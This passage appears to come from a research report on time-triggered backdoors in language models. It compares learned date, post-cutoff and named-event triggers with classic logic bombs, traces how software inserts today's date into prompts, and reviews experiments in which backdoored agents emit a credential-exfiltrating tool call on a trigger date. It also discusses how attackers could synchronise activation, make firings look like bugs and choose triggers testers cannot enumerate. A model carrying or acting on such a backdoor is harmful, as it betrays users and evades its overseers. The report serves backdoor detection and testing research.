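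Language models are closer to the NuGet case, because a copy does nothing between requests. A date-triggered backdoor cannot act at midnight on the trigger date unless a person or program is using the copy then. Busy agents would act within minutes of the date appearing in their context. An assistant that a small firm opens on Mondays would not act until Monday, and then only if its context contained the date. By then the firm might have heard about the copies that had already acted.

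Shamoon and the Korean wiper used local time to trigger, which makes no difference within one time zone but would spread a worldwide attack across a day.

### What a known date gives defenders

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and its operators used it to control the machines it infected. A version from early 2009 was set to change how it looked for new instructions on April 1. Until then, infected machines had tried 250 internet addresses a day. From that date, the new version would generate 50,000 addresses a day and try 500 of them (Hypponen, 2009). The change was meant to overwhelm defenders, who had been registering or blocking the addresses before the operators could use them.

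Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how investigators used the roughly four weeks between analysing the program and its trigger date. The new addresses were spread over 110 top-level domains, the endings of internet names. ICANN, which coordinates these names, contacted the registries that run the endings to get the addresses registered or blocked. An industry group prepared instructions for internet providers and companies.

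On April 1, Microsoft (2009) saw infected machines begin to use the new list but saw no new attacks. The preparations do not fully explain this. The change only altered how the machines looked for instructions, and Hypponen had predicted that nothing visible would happen. The change also affected only one version of Conficker. The Conficker Working Group (2010) estimated that nearly a million machines had moved to that version, while most infected machines had an older one with no such date.

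Anyone who watched the worm only on its deadline would have missed the harm it did afterward. Later in April, machines with the new version downloaded other malware and a fake antivirus program, according to eWeek's *Conficker*.

Knowing the trigger date in advance helps only people who act on it. Researchers discovered CIH in June 1998, ten months before it destroyed hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had evidently not removed it. The South Korean banks and broadcasters had no advance warning. By SecureWorks' timeline, they noticed unusual activity at 2:15 p.m., and an antivirus company obtained a sample of the malware about two hours later. Users of the NuGet packages that wait for a future date have the most notice, with 21 months between Socket's report and the first date. Users of Sharp7Extend had no such notice, because it starts doing damage when it is installed.

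### Changing the clock

The obvious defence against a program that acts on a date is to keep the computer from reaching that date. In February 1992 the Los Angeles Times (1992) suggested three ways to escape Michelangelo: leave the PC off on March 6, keep it running through the date, or change its clock. Changing the clock works against a virus that reads the date from it. Keeping the PC running was riskier, because a power failure on March 6 would restart the machine and trigger the virus. Lawrence Magid, the columnist who had given that advice, added this warning a week later.

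Scattered reports on March 5, 1992, described Michelangelo activating a day early. The computers involved had skipped February 29, so their calendars were a day ahead.

Setting computers' clocks back was suggested as protection in South Korea, but it failed because, as SecureWorks pointed out, some variants of the malware ignored the time. A defender who had tested only the sample with the date check would have wrongly thought that machines infected with the other variants were safe. Shamoon's operators could also replace the date in its code by sending a new one from their control server. A 2018 version carried a date in December 2017, which Trend Micro's *New Version of Disk-Wiping Shamoon/Disttrack Spotted* (2018) describes as probably a way to make it run immediately.

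Shamoon also set the date on infected computers to a random day between August 1 and 20, 2012. It overwrote disks using a commercial driver on a trial licence, and changing the date let the driver keep working after the trial had expired. PC owners had used the same method to avoid triggering the Michelangelo virus.

### Coded and learned conditions

Pandya could give one of the NuGet trigger dates to the millisecond, because the code stores it as a number. Analysts can find mistakes in a coded condition in the same way, without waiting for them to occur. Kaspersky's researchers saw that Shamoon compared months without properly taking the year into account, so it would have treated February 2013 as earlier than August 2012. Brod (2013), in *South Korean Wipers and Spear Phishing E-mails*, shows a related Korean sample whose entire condition was

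$$
100 \times (100 \times \text{month} + \text{day}) + \text{hour} \geq 32{,}015
$$

The left side equals 32,015 at 3 p.m. on March 20. Because the formula does not include the year, the condition would hold until the end of December, fail on January 1, and hold again from the following March.

Investigators cannot read a learned condition directly from a model, because it is spread over the weights. They have to infer it from the model's behaviour, for instance by giving the model later dates and watching what it does. Even complete results from a thousand prompts would not establish what the model does on the next one.

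Malicious code can go unnoticed even when anyone can read it. The NuGet packages were public for at least ten months before Socket's report, and one of the dates in Sharp7Extend was encrypted to hide it. But once one person had found the 20 lines, every copy of those packages was known to be malicious, and antivirus companies can search for the same pattern on millions of machines. Such searches work less well for models, because a model made by further training a backdoored one may share no exact pattern with it.

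The two kinds of trigger also differ in where they get the date. A logic bomb reads a single date from the operating system, which is right unless the clock is wrong, and dates in other files don't affect it. A model has only its context, which may contain several dates or none. A learned trigger should therefore activate early more often than a logic bomb, and fail to activate in more copies after the date. This is a problem for an attacker who needs every copy to act at the same hour, but it may be good enough for one who only needs most copies to act within the same week.

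Unreliability may help to hide the attack. The NuGet attacker added randomness so that the crashes would look like bugs. A backdoor that fires on one request in five would also look like a bug, even if the attacker didn't plan it that way, because people already expect language models to make occasional strange mistakes.

The larger advantage of a learned trigger is that it can respond to a wider range of conditions. Lu could tie his code to an event because the company's directory recorded it in a fixed place and format. An ordinary program meant to react to a change of government would need a data source that reliably reported one, and its author would have to know years in advance what that source would look like. A language model could recognize the event from a headline, an email or a user's remark, even if nobody had foreseen the wording.

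## A date, an unfamiliar event and a named event compared as triggers

A backdoor's author can tie a learned condition to the state of the world in three main ways. An absolute-date trigger responds to text that gives a certain day, month or year as the present one. A post-cutoff trigger responds to text about anything at all that happened after the end of the model's training data. A named-event trigger responds to text that reports one particular event, such as a stated person taking office. With *T(c)* again standing for the yes-or-no test on the context *c*:

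$$
\begin{aligned}
T_{\text{date}}(c) = 1 &\iff c \text{ gives today's date as some } d \in S \\
T_{\text{post}}(c) = 1 &\iff c \text{ presents as fact some event later than } K \\
T_{\text{event}}(c) = 1 &\iff c \text{ presents the event } E \text{ as fact}
\end{aligned}
$$

*S* is the set of dates that the author chose, *K* is the end of the training data and *E* is the chosen event.

A model can be wrong about the date or an event because the text it sees is wrong, as when a server's clock runs a year fast, or because it misreads accurate text, for example by treating a scene in a novel as news. Better training can reduce misreading, but it can't help with the fast clock, because the model may see exactly the same text when that date is correct.

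### A date that the author picks

An author who chooses January 1, 2031 as the trigger decides, before anyone installs the model, when the backdoor can first act. The set *S* may cover a limited period, such as the year 2031, or every date from January 1, 2031 onwards. A copy that nobody uses during 2031 would never act in the first case, but in the second it would act the next time somebody used it.

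Experiments don't always show whether a backdoor is triggered only by dates in one year or by every date after a cutoff. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small tool-using model to misbehave when the system prompt gives a date in 2026. It misbehaved in 99.6 percent of those cases, compared with 0.7 percent for dates from 2015 to 2025. Their introduction describes a model that changes once the date reaches January 1, 2026. But they rewarded misbehaviour in 2026 and good behaviour in earlier years, and no test used a later year, so the model might or might not return to normal on January 1, 2027.

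The backdoor's author cannot cancel a date trigger after release, but anyone who can put text in front of the model can easily set it off early by writing a later date. This includes testers, as well as a user who innocently asks what the model would do if it were 2031.

However, a false date may conflict with a true one. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer told four models to behave as though it were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave February 12, also with high confidence. The same conflict would affect a backdoor that responds to the date, and two models with identical instructions could resolve it differently.

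An operator can also keep the date from advancing by accident. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined six open models whose chat templates, the code that arranges messages into a model's input, add a date. Five take it from the machine's clock. Llama 3.1's template uses July 26, 2024, unless the surrounding software supplies another date. With that default, the date would never reach 2031, and a trigger for July 2024 would always be satisfied. On the other five, a wrong clock could set off the backdoor years early.

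### Any news from after the cutoff

The day a post-cutoff trigger becomes available depends on *K*, which depends on when the developer stopped collecting data, so nobody picks that day. Developers release a model some months after they stop collecting data, so the trigger is available from the first day of service, and any recent news item in the context is enough to activate it.

Claude Opus 4.6 was released on February 5, 2026, according to Willison, and its training data end in August 2025. If it had a backdoor triggered by news from after its training cutoff, which nobody has reported, about half a year of news could have set it off on the day of release. This kind of trigger is therefore better suited to distinguishing real use from tests on older text than to activating a backdoor at a chosen time.

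The product's system prompt can itself supply the news. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a system prompt containing a notice that the company suspended access to two sister models on June 12 and restored it on July 1, and that these events came after the model's training cutoff. This prompt would satisfy a post-cutoff trigger in every conversation it opens, and the model would not have to work out that the events were new.

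To stop such a trigger from firing, an operator would have to keep all recent text out of the model's context, which would leave an agent that answers email with very little to do. An invented news story with a late enough date could set the trigger off early.

Most mistakes arise because an event that is unfamiliar to the model did not necessarily happen after *K*, and one that happened after *K* may not look unfamiliar. A model has never read about most council meetings and small bankruptcies, whatever year they took place. Events from the last months before *K* can also look new, because the data cover them thinly. Conversely, "The council approved the budget last night" may well report something that happened after *K*, but nothing in the sentence shows this. Experiments are needed to find out how well models make this distinction.

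The boundary a model learns may also differ from *K*. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a model with a backdoor of this general type, which responds normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and repeats a hostile phrase when headlines from July 2023 are present. When the two sets of examples are years apart, the learned boundary could fall anywhere between them.

### One event chosen in advance

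Someone who plants a backdoor triggered by a named event chooses the event but often not when it happens. The law sets the date of a presidential inauguration, so this trigger is almost as exact as a calendar date, but if it names a particular person, that person may lose the election. A resignation or an earthquake has no schedule and may never happen.

The author has much more control over the trigger if it is an event he can cause. Someone who runs a company could make its merger announcement the trigger, then wait for a convenient week to announce it, or never announce it. He couldn't delay or cancel a date. Other people can prevent the activation only by preventing the event or by keeping reports of it away from the model. Correcting the reports later doesn't help much, since a correction usually repeats the original claim.

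The description of the event has to be specific. Donald Trump took office in 2017 and again in 2025, so "Trump takes office" already fits thousands of articles from the first occasion. A backdoored model would also miss its trigger if it discounted true reports of the event. According to Willison, Anthropic once stated the second inauguration in a system prompt because the model had denied that Trump was president. It did so because of its early training cutoff and its information about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

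Rumours, satire and hypothetical questions such as "If she becomes chancellor, what happens to pensions?" can falsely activate the backdoor. Denials can too, because a sentence like "The minister has not resigned" contains almost every word of the report meant to trigger it.

### Hard cases

The line "© 2026" at the foot of a web page mentions the year without giving it as today's date, so it does not satisfy an absolute-date trigger under the definition above. It is still fair evidence that 2026 has begun, since few site owners claim copyright for a future year. A model might respond to it for that reason or because the digits match. The error rates in *Sleeper Cell* are little help in predicting this, because the dates in that paper were in the system prompt. The line also doesn't satisfy a post-cutoff trigger for a model whose training data end in 2025, because it indicates that the page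 is recent but reports no event.

Other dates are ambiguous even when they refer to today. The date 1/2/2031 means January 2 to an American and February 1 to most Europeans. A Thai government letter written in 2026 carries the year 2569, because Thailand counts from the death of the Buddha.

A novel set in 2031 satisfies none of the three triggers, because it presents nothing as fact. But a user might paste in one page, without the title, in which it is March 2031 and a new president has been in office for six weeks. The page contains a date, an unfamiliar event and possibly the named event, and nothing marks it as fiction, so a model might mistake it for fact, as might a human reader. The only clue may be the user's request, such as asking the model to correct the spelling in "my next chapter".

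If an analyst correctly forecasts in 2026 that a central bank will cut interest rates in March 2029, the article satisfies neither event trigger, even for somebody who reads it in April 2029, because it does not present the cut as something that has happened. A newspaper report from the day of the cut satisfies both. The difference in wording may be as small as that between the headlines "Bank to cut rates" and "Bank cuts rates".

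A scheduled event can satisfy the post-cutoff trigger without looking unfamiliar. A model with a 2026 cutoff may have been trained on a lot of text about the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, so a report that the Games have opened may look familiar even though it describes something later than *K*.

### Two models and one headline

The same headline can satisfy a post-cutoff trigger in one model and not in another. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, five months later than for Opus 4.6, so a headline about an event in October 2025 falls after the cutoff for Opus 4.6 but before the cutoff for Opus 4.7. The exact day can also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as that model's cutoff, so a report of Anthropic's suspension on June 12 falls after that cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, which is not precise enough to show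 whether its training data include June 12.

Date and named-event triggers don't have this problem because their conditions don't involve *K*. If contaminated web text gave several developers' models the same backdoor with a trigger date of May 1, 2026, copies of all those models could act on that day. With a post-cutoff trigger, each model could start acting at its own release. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Odd behaviour in the older model during those weeks could have warned the people testing the newer one.

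Models of one generation are a partial exception. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 the same cutoff, so roughly the same headlines would be new to all four. However, when van Adrichem and colleagues estimated the current year implied by the verb tenses that 13 models prefer, their estimates differed from the actual cutoffs by 0.85 years on average. They measured tense rather than news, but the result makes a sharp learned boundary at *K* seem unlikely.

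### How many copies act within a window

Synchrony within a given window is the product of two numbers:

$$
\text{synchrony} = q \times r
$$

Here *q* is the share of copies whose context receives the trigger within the window, and *r* is the share of those copies that respond. The formula is exact as long as *r* refers only to copies that received the trigger. It would be wrong to apply an *r* measured in a laboratory test to agents that get their text in other ways.

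An invented example shows how the two numbers work. Suppose 1,000 agents run on the same backdoored weights, and the window is one day.

| Trigger | Receive it (*q*) | Respond (*r*) | Active agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date that the software writes into the context | 80% | 90% | 720 |
| A headline that agents meet while browsing | 20% | 70% | 140 |

The date activates about five times as many agents as the headline, and most of the gap comes from *q*. Even if every agent that read the headline responded, only 200 would act. An attacker who relied on the headline would gain more from reaching more agents than from making the backdoor more reliable, and a defender would gain most by reducing whichever number is easier to control.

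A longer window usually adds more activations for the headline than for the date. The 200 agents whose software never supplies the date may not receive it next week either, while news keeps spreading. If the headline reached 60 percent of the agents within a week, 420 would be active by then. The gain depends largely on whether signs of the event keep showing up in ordinary text. A storm drops out of the news, but a new president's name appears with the title in emails, forms and articles for years, and a model might respond to these even though none reports the inauguration.

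Repetition also raises *r*. An agent that responds to the trigger in one in twenty contexts that contain it, and works through 50 such contexts in a day, has a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent, of acting at least once. This assumes that the contexts are independent. If an unusual system prompt layout keeps the agent from responding to the trigger, it may fail to respond all 50 times.

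The value of *q* can differ for the same weights. Qwen3's own template adds no date, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the correct date from the model when they called it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers. They had left the system prompt empty and given the model no tools or internet access.

A developer can also raise *q* for an event in one step. When Anthropic adds news to the system prompt of its apps, that news reaches new conversations in those apps regardless of what the users read. A named event could then trigger those copies in as synchronised a way as a date could, though nobody outside the company could choose the day.

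### Twenty-six hours of midnights

A date begins at different times around the world. Clocks in the easternmost islands of Kiribati run 14 hours ahead of UTC, the reference for all time zones, and the nominal time at two uninhabited American islands in the Pacific is 12 hours behind UTC. Local midnight therefore takes 26 hours to pass around the world, or 25 if only inhabited places count. For example, January 1, 2031 begins in eastern Kiribati at 10:00 UTC on December 31 and at the two American islands at noon UTC the next day.

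If every copy acted at midnight local time, their actions would be spread over a day and some operators would have a warning. Copies in Sydney would act 16 hours before copies in New York, which might be enough time for a company to switch off its agents if the news travelled quickly and someone was working on New Year's Eve.

This spread disappears when the machines use the same time zone. Servers rented from Amazon's cloud service use UTC by default, according to AWS's *Change the time zone of your instance*. Software that copies the server's date into the context would therefore change to January 1 at the same instant in every country, which is 7 p.m. on December 31 in New York and 9 a.m. on January 1 in Tokyo. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave today's date out of their prompts because the model already has the date in UTC.

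A date trigger may not follow a user's local date even when the developer supplies it. In August 2026 a developer reported, in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, that attaching OpenAI's web search tool to a request adds a UTC date even if the model never searches. It was 10:40 p.m. on August 13 in Bogotá, and the developer's system message gave the correct local date, but the model answered August 14. Stating the time zone and stressing that the local date was correct made no difference. For users in Bogotá, a date trigger on such a system would be met from 7 p.m. the evening before.

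Even with one clock, idle copies still wait for their next request, and programs on laptops and phones may go on using local time.

### Triggers that count

Researchers often group date triggers with triggers based on a running count. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) put both under "temporal build-up" in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, alongside earlier work in which the stated year switches a model between harmless and malicious behaviour. Both kinds delay activation, but a count does not make separate copies of a model activate at the same moment.

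Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, added a small counting module to BERT, an older language model, used here to classify short texts. The module counts the inputs that contain certain words, and the model behaves normally until the count reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 500, the attack almost never worked before the 400th such input, worked occasionally between 400 and 500, and succeeded nearly every time after that. The model needs this module because fixed weights cannot store a running total. The counting trigger therefore depends on both the context and a stored number, whereas a date trigger in the weights depends only on the context.

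Ding and colleagues argue that an attacker could time the outbreak to match a particular event. Their example is a financial chatbot that answers questions about a certain stock honestly up to 10,000 times and then recommends it on the day of a planned fraud. This works only if the attacker can predict how many such questions the chatbot will receive. A copy that receives 1,000 a day reaches the threshold after ten days, while one that receives 20 a day takes 500 days.

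By default, the count also returns to zero when somebody reloads the model. A copy that gets 1,000 questions a day and restarts weekly would never reach a threshold above 7,000, so it would never act. Splitting the same traffic evenly among ten servers, each with its own count, would make the wait ten times as long. A small version of this problem appears in Ding and colleagues' results, where a threshold of 500 falls early in a large dataset and late in a small one.

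Imu and colleagues count only different trigger words, so repeating a word adds nothing. As the count grows, the model moves through four stages: sound reasoning, reasoning with gaps, false reasoning that still reaches the right answer, and wrong answers. Two customers who install the same model on the same day could be at different stages a month later because one asks about a wider range of subjects.

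*MetaBackdoor* describes a "time bomb" attack that is triggered by the length of the conversation rather than by a clock. In chats under 500 tokens, the model produced the malicious tool request about 1 percent of the time, and in longer ones it often did so without any text from the attacker. Each conversation reaches the trigger length at its own pace, and a new conversation starts from zero. An attacker who wants thousands of copies to act together has to combine the length count with something that all of them can observe, such as the date.

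### The three triggers side by side

For testers, the triggers differ mostly in how many possibilities there are to try. A date trigger leaves at most 3,653 days to try per decade. To test for an unfamiliar-event trigger, testers can usually draw on some months of real news from after the model's training cutoff by the time it is ready for release. For a named-event trigger, nobody can list every event that the backdoor's author might have chosen. In the table, "precision" means how exactly the author can fix the moment of activation in advance.

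| | Synchrony | Precision | False activation | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute date | High where software supplies the date, with a spread of up to 26 hours if copies use local time | To the day, with no way to cancel | Wrong clocks, hypothetical dates, dates in fiction and old documents | Easiest, since a tester can change the date in the prompt, but a trigger for a single day takes many attempts |
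| Post-cutoff event | Low across models with different cutoffs; within one model, copies start whenever they first meet recent news | Very low, because the trigger is available from release | Obscure older events, invented news, fiction | Fairly easy with real news from after the cutoff |
| Named event | Varies with how widely and quickly the news spreads | To the day for a scheduled event or one the author can cause, otherwise low | Rumours, satire, denials, similar events in the past | Hardest, because the tester has to guess the event |

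## How today's date gets into the prompt

Much of the software around language models automatically inserts today's date into the context, so a date trigger can reach a large share of a model's copies without any effort by the attacker.

### From the clock to the weights

Computers commonly keep time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. When the count stands at 1,781,717,655, it is 5:34 p.m. UTC on June 17, 2026. Suppose that somebody sends a question at that moment to a copy of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, on a rented server:

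1. The server passes the question to the model's chat template.
2. The template asks the operating system for the date, which the operating system works out from the count of seconds and the server's time zone.
3. The template puts "17 Jun 2026" into a short preamble above the question, directly below a line that gives the model's training cutoff as December 2023.
4. The tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, makes one token each of the day and the month and two of the year.
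5. The model calculates its answer from these tokens and those of the question.

Neither the user nor the server's owner typed the date, and neither sees it without inspecting the finished input.

Developers add the date because models handle many ordinary requests badly without it. The chatbot company Watermelon tells its customers that the date lets a chatbot count the days until an appointment and understand phrases such as "next week". Vaughan (2026), in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to fix every problem reported this week. Vaughan considers typing the date by hand a poor substitute because people forget and because it covers only the first turn of a long session.

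### Six chat templates

The six templates that Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh examined in *The Date You Didn't Set* differ in where they get the date and when they leave it out. The table shows what each would insert on June 17, 2026, with its default settings.

| Model | Developer | Inserted date | Source | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 17 Jun 2026 | Clock | Older software inserts 26 Jul 2024 |
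| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 26 Jul 2024 | Fixed text | The surrounding software can supply another date |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 17 June 2026 | Clock | A command in the system prompt removes the date |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | June 17, 2026 | Clock | The developer's own system prompt replaces the date |
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | 2026-06-17 | Clock | The developer's own system prompt replaces the date |
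| gpt-oss 20B | OpenAI | 2026-06-17 | Clock | None reported |

The exception for Llama 3.2 comes from Transformers, a software library that many people use to run open models. Early versions of the library lacked the function that reads the clock. With those versions, the template uses the same fixed date as Llama 3.1.

All six templates also print a fixed training cutoff just before the date, so the input shows how much time has passed since training.

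The study needed models whose templates insert a date, so these six don't show how common such templates are. Most new fine-tunes and adapters derive from Qwen models, and Qwen3's template has no date line. If other Qwen templates also lack one, most new fine-tunes and adapters get the date from another part of the system or not at all.

### Eleven evaluation programs

Evaluation programs give a model standard tests and score its answers. Changing only the date can alter some of those answers, so Zahran and colleagues checked the code of eleven widely used programs. None of them keeps the date constant by default.

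Five of the programs apply the model's chat template by default, and four apply it only if the user turns it on. The other two leave it to the company that hosts the model. A model whose template reads the clock therefore usually gets the date of the test run.

The prompt sometimes contains an old date. Logs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, show that a test of Llama 3.2 on September 27, 2024 used July 26, 2024 as the current date. If the template takes the date from the computer's clock, a test in 2030 can't reveal a backdoor that waits for 2031, but the same test a year later might. If the date is always July 26, 2024, the test will miss the backdoor in every year.

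Few records can be used to find out later which date a model received. Three of the programs can save the complete input, but only in optional or access-restricted logs. A fourth, Stanford's HELM, keeps it in a cache. None records the date as a separate item in its results.

Zahran and colleagues found 16 papers from major conferences that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. Thirteen of the papers name the type of graphics chip, but none gives the date of the run.

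### Coding agents

Coding harnesses write the date into the context themselves, so it can reach a model whose template has no date line. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, adds lines to the system prompt that give the working directory, the operating system and the date. The date comes from the clock and time zone of the computer that runs OpenCode. On January 1, 2031, the last line would read "Today's date: Wed Jan 01 2031".

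OpenAI's Codex also began adding the local date and time zone to the model's input in February 2026, through a code change by Celia Chen titled *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context* (2026). In her test, the input contained the date 2026-02-26 and the time zone America/Los_Angeles. According to Chen's notes, preserved in *Agent IDE*, an offshoot of Codex, the software uses UTC if it cannot determine the time zone, keeps the date when a user resumes an old session, and updates the context when the date changes. A session that runs past midnight on December 31, 2030 should therefore have the new date from the next turn.

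Vaughan writes that a Codex session has no clock and that the model can only infer the date from clues. The claim about the date conflicts with Chen's change, which supplied the date but not the time of day.

OpenAI's developers have since added an option to include the time. It is off by default and was still limited to test versions in late August 2026. When a user turns it on, Codex inserts the date and time in UTC before every request to the model, or every few requests, and again whenever it shortens a long conversation to save space. The model can also get the time from a clock tool.

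A program connected to Codex can supply the time instead of the computer's own clock. Whoever controls that program could then set off a date trigger early, or delay it for as long as no other text reveals the date.

### Chat assistants and hosted models

In July 2024, the system prompt for Claude Haiku 3 gave the current date in its second sentence, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3 システムプロンプト* (2024). Newer prompts put it near the end. The November 2026 text in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, then instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in.

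The system prompt that Anthropic publishes supplies a date to the conversations that use it, but Anthropic's other prompts may differ. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which some chats use when web search is off. It does not publish the prompts of its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork (Willison 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

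ChatGPT's prompt contained a date line in 2024. The security company SPLX got the chatbot to print a prompt with a knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and a current date of July 21, 2024. Text that a chatbot prints about itself can be inaccurate, but OpenAI now confirms in its documentation that its newer models receive the date.

Some models receive today's date in a hidden system prompt even when a developer uses them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a hosted model and get the reply. In August 2025 Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer. He then added a system prompt that told the model to speak French, and it gave the same date in French, so his system prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

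The hidden date that OpenAI inserts can override the developer's instructions. One developer told GPT-5 mini to assume a different date, but the model kept to the hidden one, and its output attributed this to following the system message over the developer's instruction. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the developer asked OpenAI for a way to switch off or override the inserted date.

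### Dates in files, logs and emails

An agent also comes across many dates that nobody put there to tell it the time. They differ in what they reveal about today.

| Source | What enters the context | What it shows about today |
|---|---|---|
| File timestamps | When somebody last changed a file | Today is that day or later |
| Server logs | The time of each event | Usually close to today if the server is running |
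| Emails | When somebody sent the message | Close to today for new mail |
| Calendar tools | Past and future appointments | Little, unless the tool marks the current day |
| Search results | When somebody published a page | Today is that day or later |

Vaughan points out that such clues are weak, because a model that sees only old files cannot tell whether the conversation is taking place around the time of the last edit or six months later, in a project that nobody has touched since.

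An up-to-date source matters less for a trigger that covers every date from January 1, 2031 onwards. A file modified in March 2031 shows that the condition holds, even if the agent reads it in 2033. A trigger for one particular day needs a current source, such as a log from a running server.

Calendars can cause false activations, because a calendar in 2029 may already list a meeting planned for January 2031. Computers with wrong clocks also produce files and log entries with future dates, which an agent may read long before the trigger date.

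### A line that reaches almost everyone

If a bank's software adds the current date to every request for as long as it is in use, the bank itself would supply the trigger for a date-based backdoor in its chatbot.

The line also has the same wording for everyone who uses a product on the same day and in the same time zone. A backdoor should activate more reliably on this familiar wording than on a date in an arbitrary email. But the wording varies between products. A backdoor designed only for Llama's "01 Jan 2031" might not activate on gpt-oss's "2031-01-01" or on a date in another language. The near-perfect activation in *Sleeper Cell* might not hold when the format changes.

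Prompt caching gives developers a reason to keep the wording uniform. To save money and time, a provider stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. If the text differs at some point, the provider must recalculate everything from there on. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put fixed text first and changing text last, and Willison says caching is probably why the date comes so late in Claude's prompt.

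A date line that includes the time to the second changes with every request, which can prevent caching. A developer described this problem in January 2026 in *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*. Caching stopped working when a new release of his software added the time to the date line, and it worked again after he replaced the time with the word "Evening". Caching thus gives developers a reason to keep the date line the same all day. Such a line is enough for a trigger set to a certain day but not for one set to a certain minute.

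The date line is harder to investigate if a company stores only what users type and what the model answers. Its logs from December 31 and January 1 could then contain the same request with different results and no sign of what had changed. Codex is an exception because it saves the date in its session file with the rest of the context.

### Where the date is missing

Anthropic states that the system prompts for its apps do not apply to its API. A program that calls Claude through the API therefore gets no date from them, and its developer has to add one. Older OpenAI models are similar. Watermelon tells customers that chatbots based on GPT-4 do not recognise the current date, while those based on GPT-5 do.

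Even when a product puts the correct date in the prompt, the prompt may also contain a false one. Watermelon suggests that customers can instruct a chatbot to "answer as if it is always the year 2030". If the model had a backdoor triggered by that year, this instruction could set it off early.

An open model run on a private computer may get no date in its prompt, either because its template has no date line or because somebody uses the model to continue plain text without applying the template. Granite and Mistral Small also get no date if a developer writes a system prompt that doesn't include it. A company could therefore protect itself by accident against a date trigger it doesn't know about, for example by writing a system prompt with a few lines about its opening hours.

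The template alone doesn't show whether the prompt contains the date, because a hosting company or a harness can add it later. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, OpenAI's servers still inserted the date. The simplest check, which Willison used, is to ask the model for the date without stating it in the question. The correct day is almost impossible to guess, so a right answer shows that some part of the system supplied it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that no date was supplied, because the context may contain an outdated default such as July 26, 2024, or the correct date in a place where the model overlooked it.

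## Experiments that trained a model to react to a date

A date can trigger a backdoor only if the model has learned to treat that date differently from others. Matsuoka describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained models with a backdoor triggered by the year, and later safety training did not reliably remove it. In 2026, a researcher at the website Morgin.ai and a team at the company Armada separately built tool-using models with date triggers, and both published how often the backdoor activated.

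### One day in September

The Morgin experiment, published in August 2026 under the name "chkn little", used a single day, September 1, 2026, as its trigger. The model was Qwen 3.5 2B, which has about two billion parameters, with an adapter made for the purpose. It ran in the coding harness OpenCode, which included the date in the system prompt. According to PC Format's *Model AI może mieć ukryty „wyłącznik czasowy”* (2026), on the trigger date the model was to ignore an ordinary question and issue a command that created a text file with the date in its name.

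The backdoor fired on 7 of 8 familiar prompts and 9 of 10 new ones when the trigger date was present. It did not fire on any of the neighbouring dates the author tried.

The author simulated the date. PC Format covered the experiment on August 25, a week before the trigger date. The simulation matters less than it would for most time-dependent systems, because the weights have no clock. But in a simulated run, new files and log entries in the context can still carry their real August dates, which contradict the date line. On September 1 they would match it, so the success rate might have been somewhat higher on the real day, though nothing in the results shows this.

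The test depended on OpenCode running the model's command without asking for permission. Otherwise, a user who had asked about a piece of code could have seen the request to create an oddly named file and refused it.

Many real users work that way too. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes people who check an agent's commands at first, switch to automatic approval once it has been right for a while, and then read only its summaries. A trigger date a year away leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

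### A year in the system prompt

*SilentCall* is a follow-up to *Sleeper Cell*, a March 2026 paper in which the same four Armada researchers trained a model to misbehave when its system prompt gave a date in 2026. In both papers, the hidden behaviour is an extra tool call that sends the user's credentials to an outside address. An attack counts as successful if the response contains that call, whether or not the call is run.

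*Sleeper Cell* reports 99.6 percent success and 0.7 percent false activation, both averaged over 21 test runs. Pallakonda and colleagues gave the model the same requests in each run and changed only the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The requests were routine programming tasks written by another language model. The researchers had set aside 100 of them, but nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/89, so they probably scored 89. That would make almost 1,900 responses with the trigger and the same number without it, but only 89 different requests. One request that the model handled wrongly could therefore be counted as an error up to 21 times.

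The backdoor fired on all 89 triggered requests at temperatures up to 0.7 and missed two at the worst setting. In a version of the model with less training, it fired 98.1 percent of the time on average.

The false activations occurred mostly at the lowest temperatures and peaked at 2.2 percent (two of 89 requests). The paper interprets this as evidence that the training had embedded the behaviour deeply. Two requests are too few to support that conclusion, and the larger test in *SilentCall* found the opposite pattern.

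For that test, Pallakonda and colleagues used models with four and eight billion parameters and 1,000 requests in each condition. Each request appeared once with 2026 in the system message and once with an earlier year, and nothing else changed. The results at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, were:

| Models | Ordinary requests handled correctly | Fired in 2026 | Fired in earlier years |
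|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3 (2 models) | 57–60% | 0% | 0% |
| Same fine-tuning without the backdoor (2 models) | 88% | 0% | 0% |
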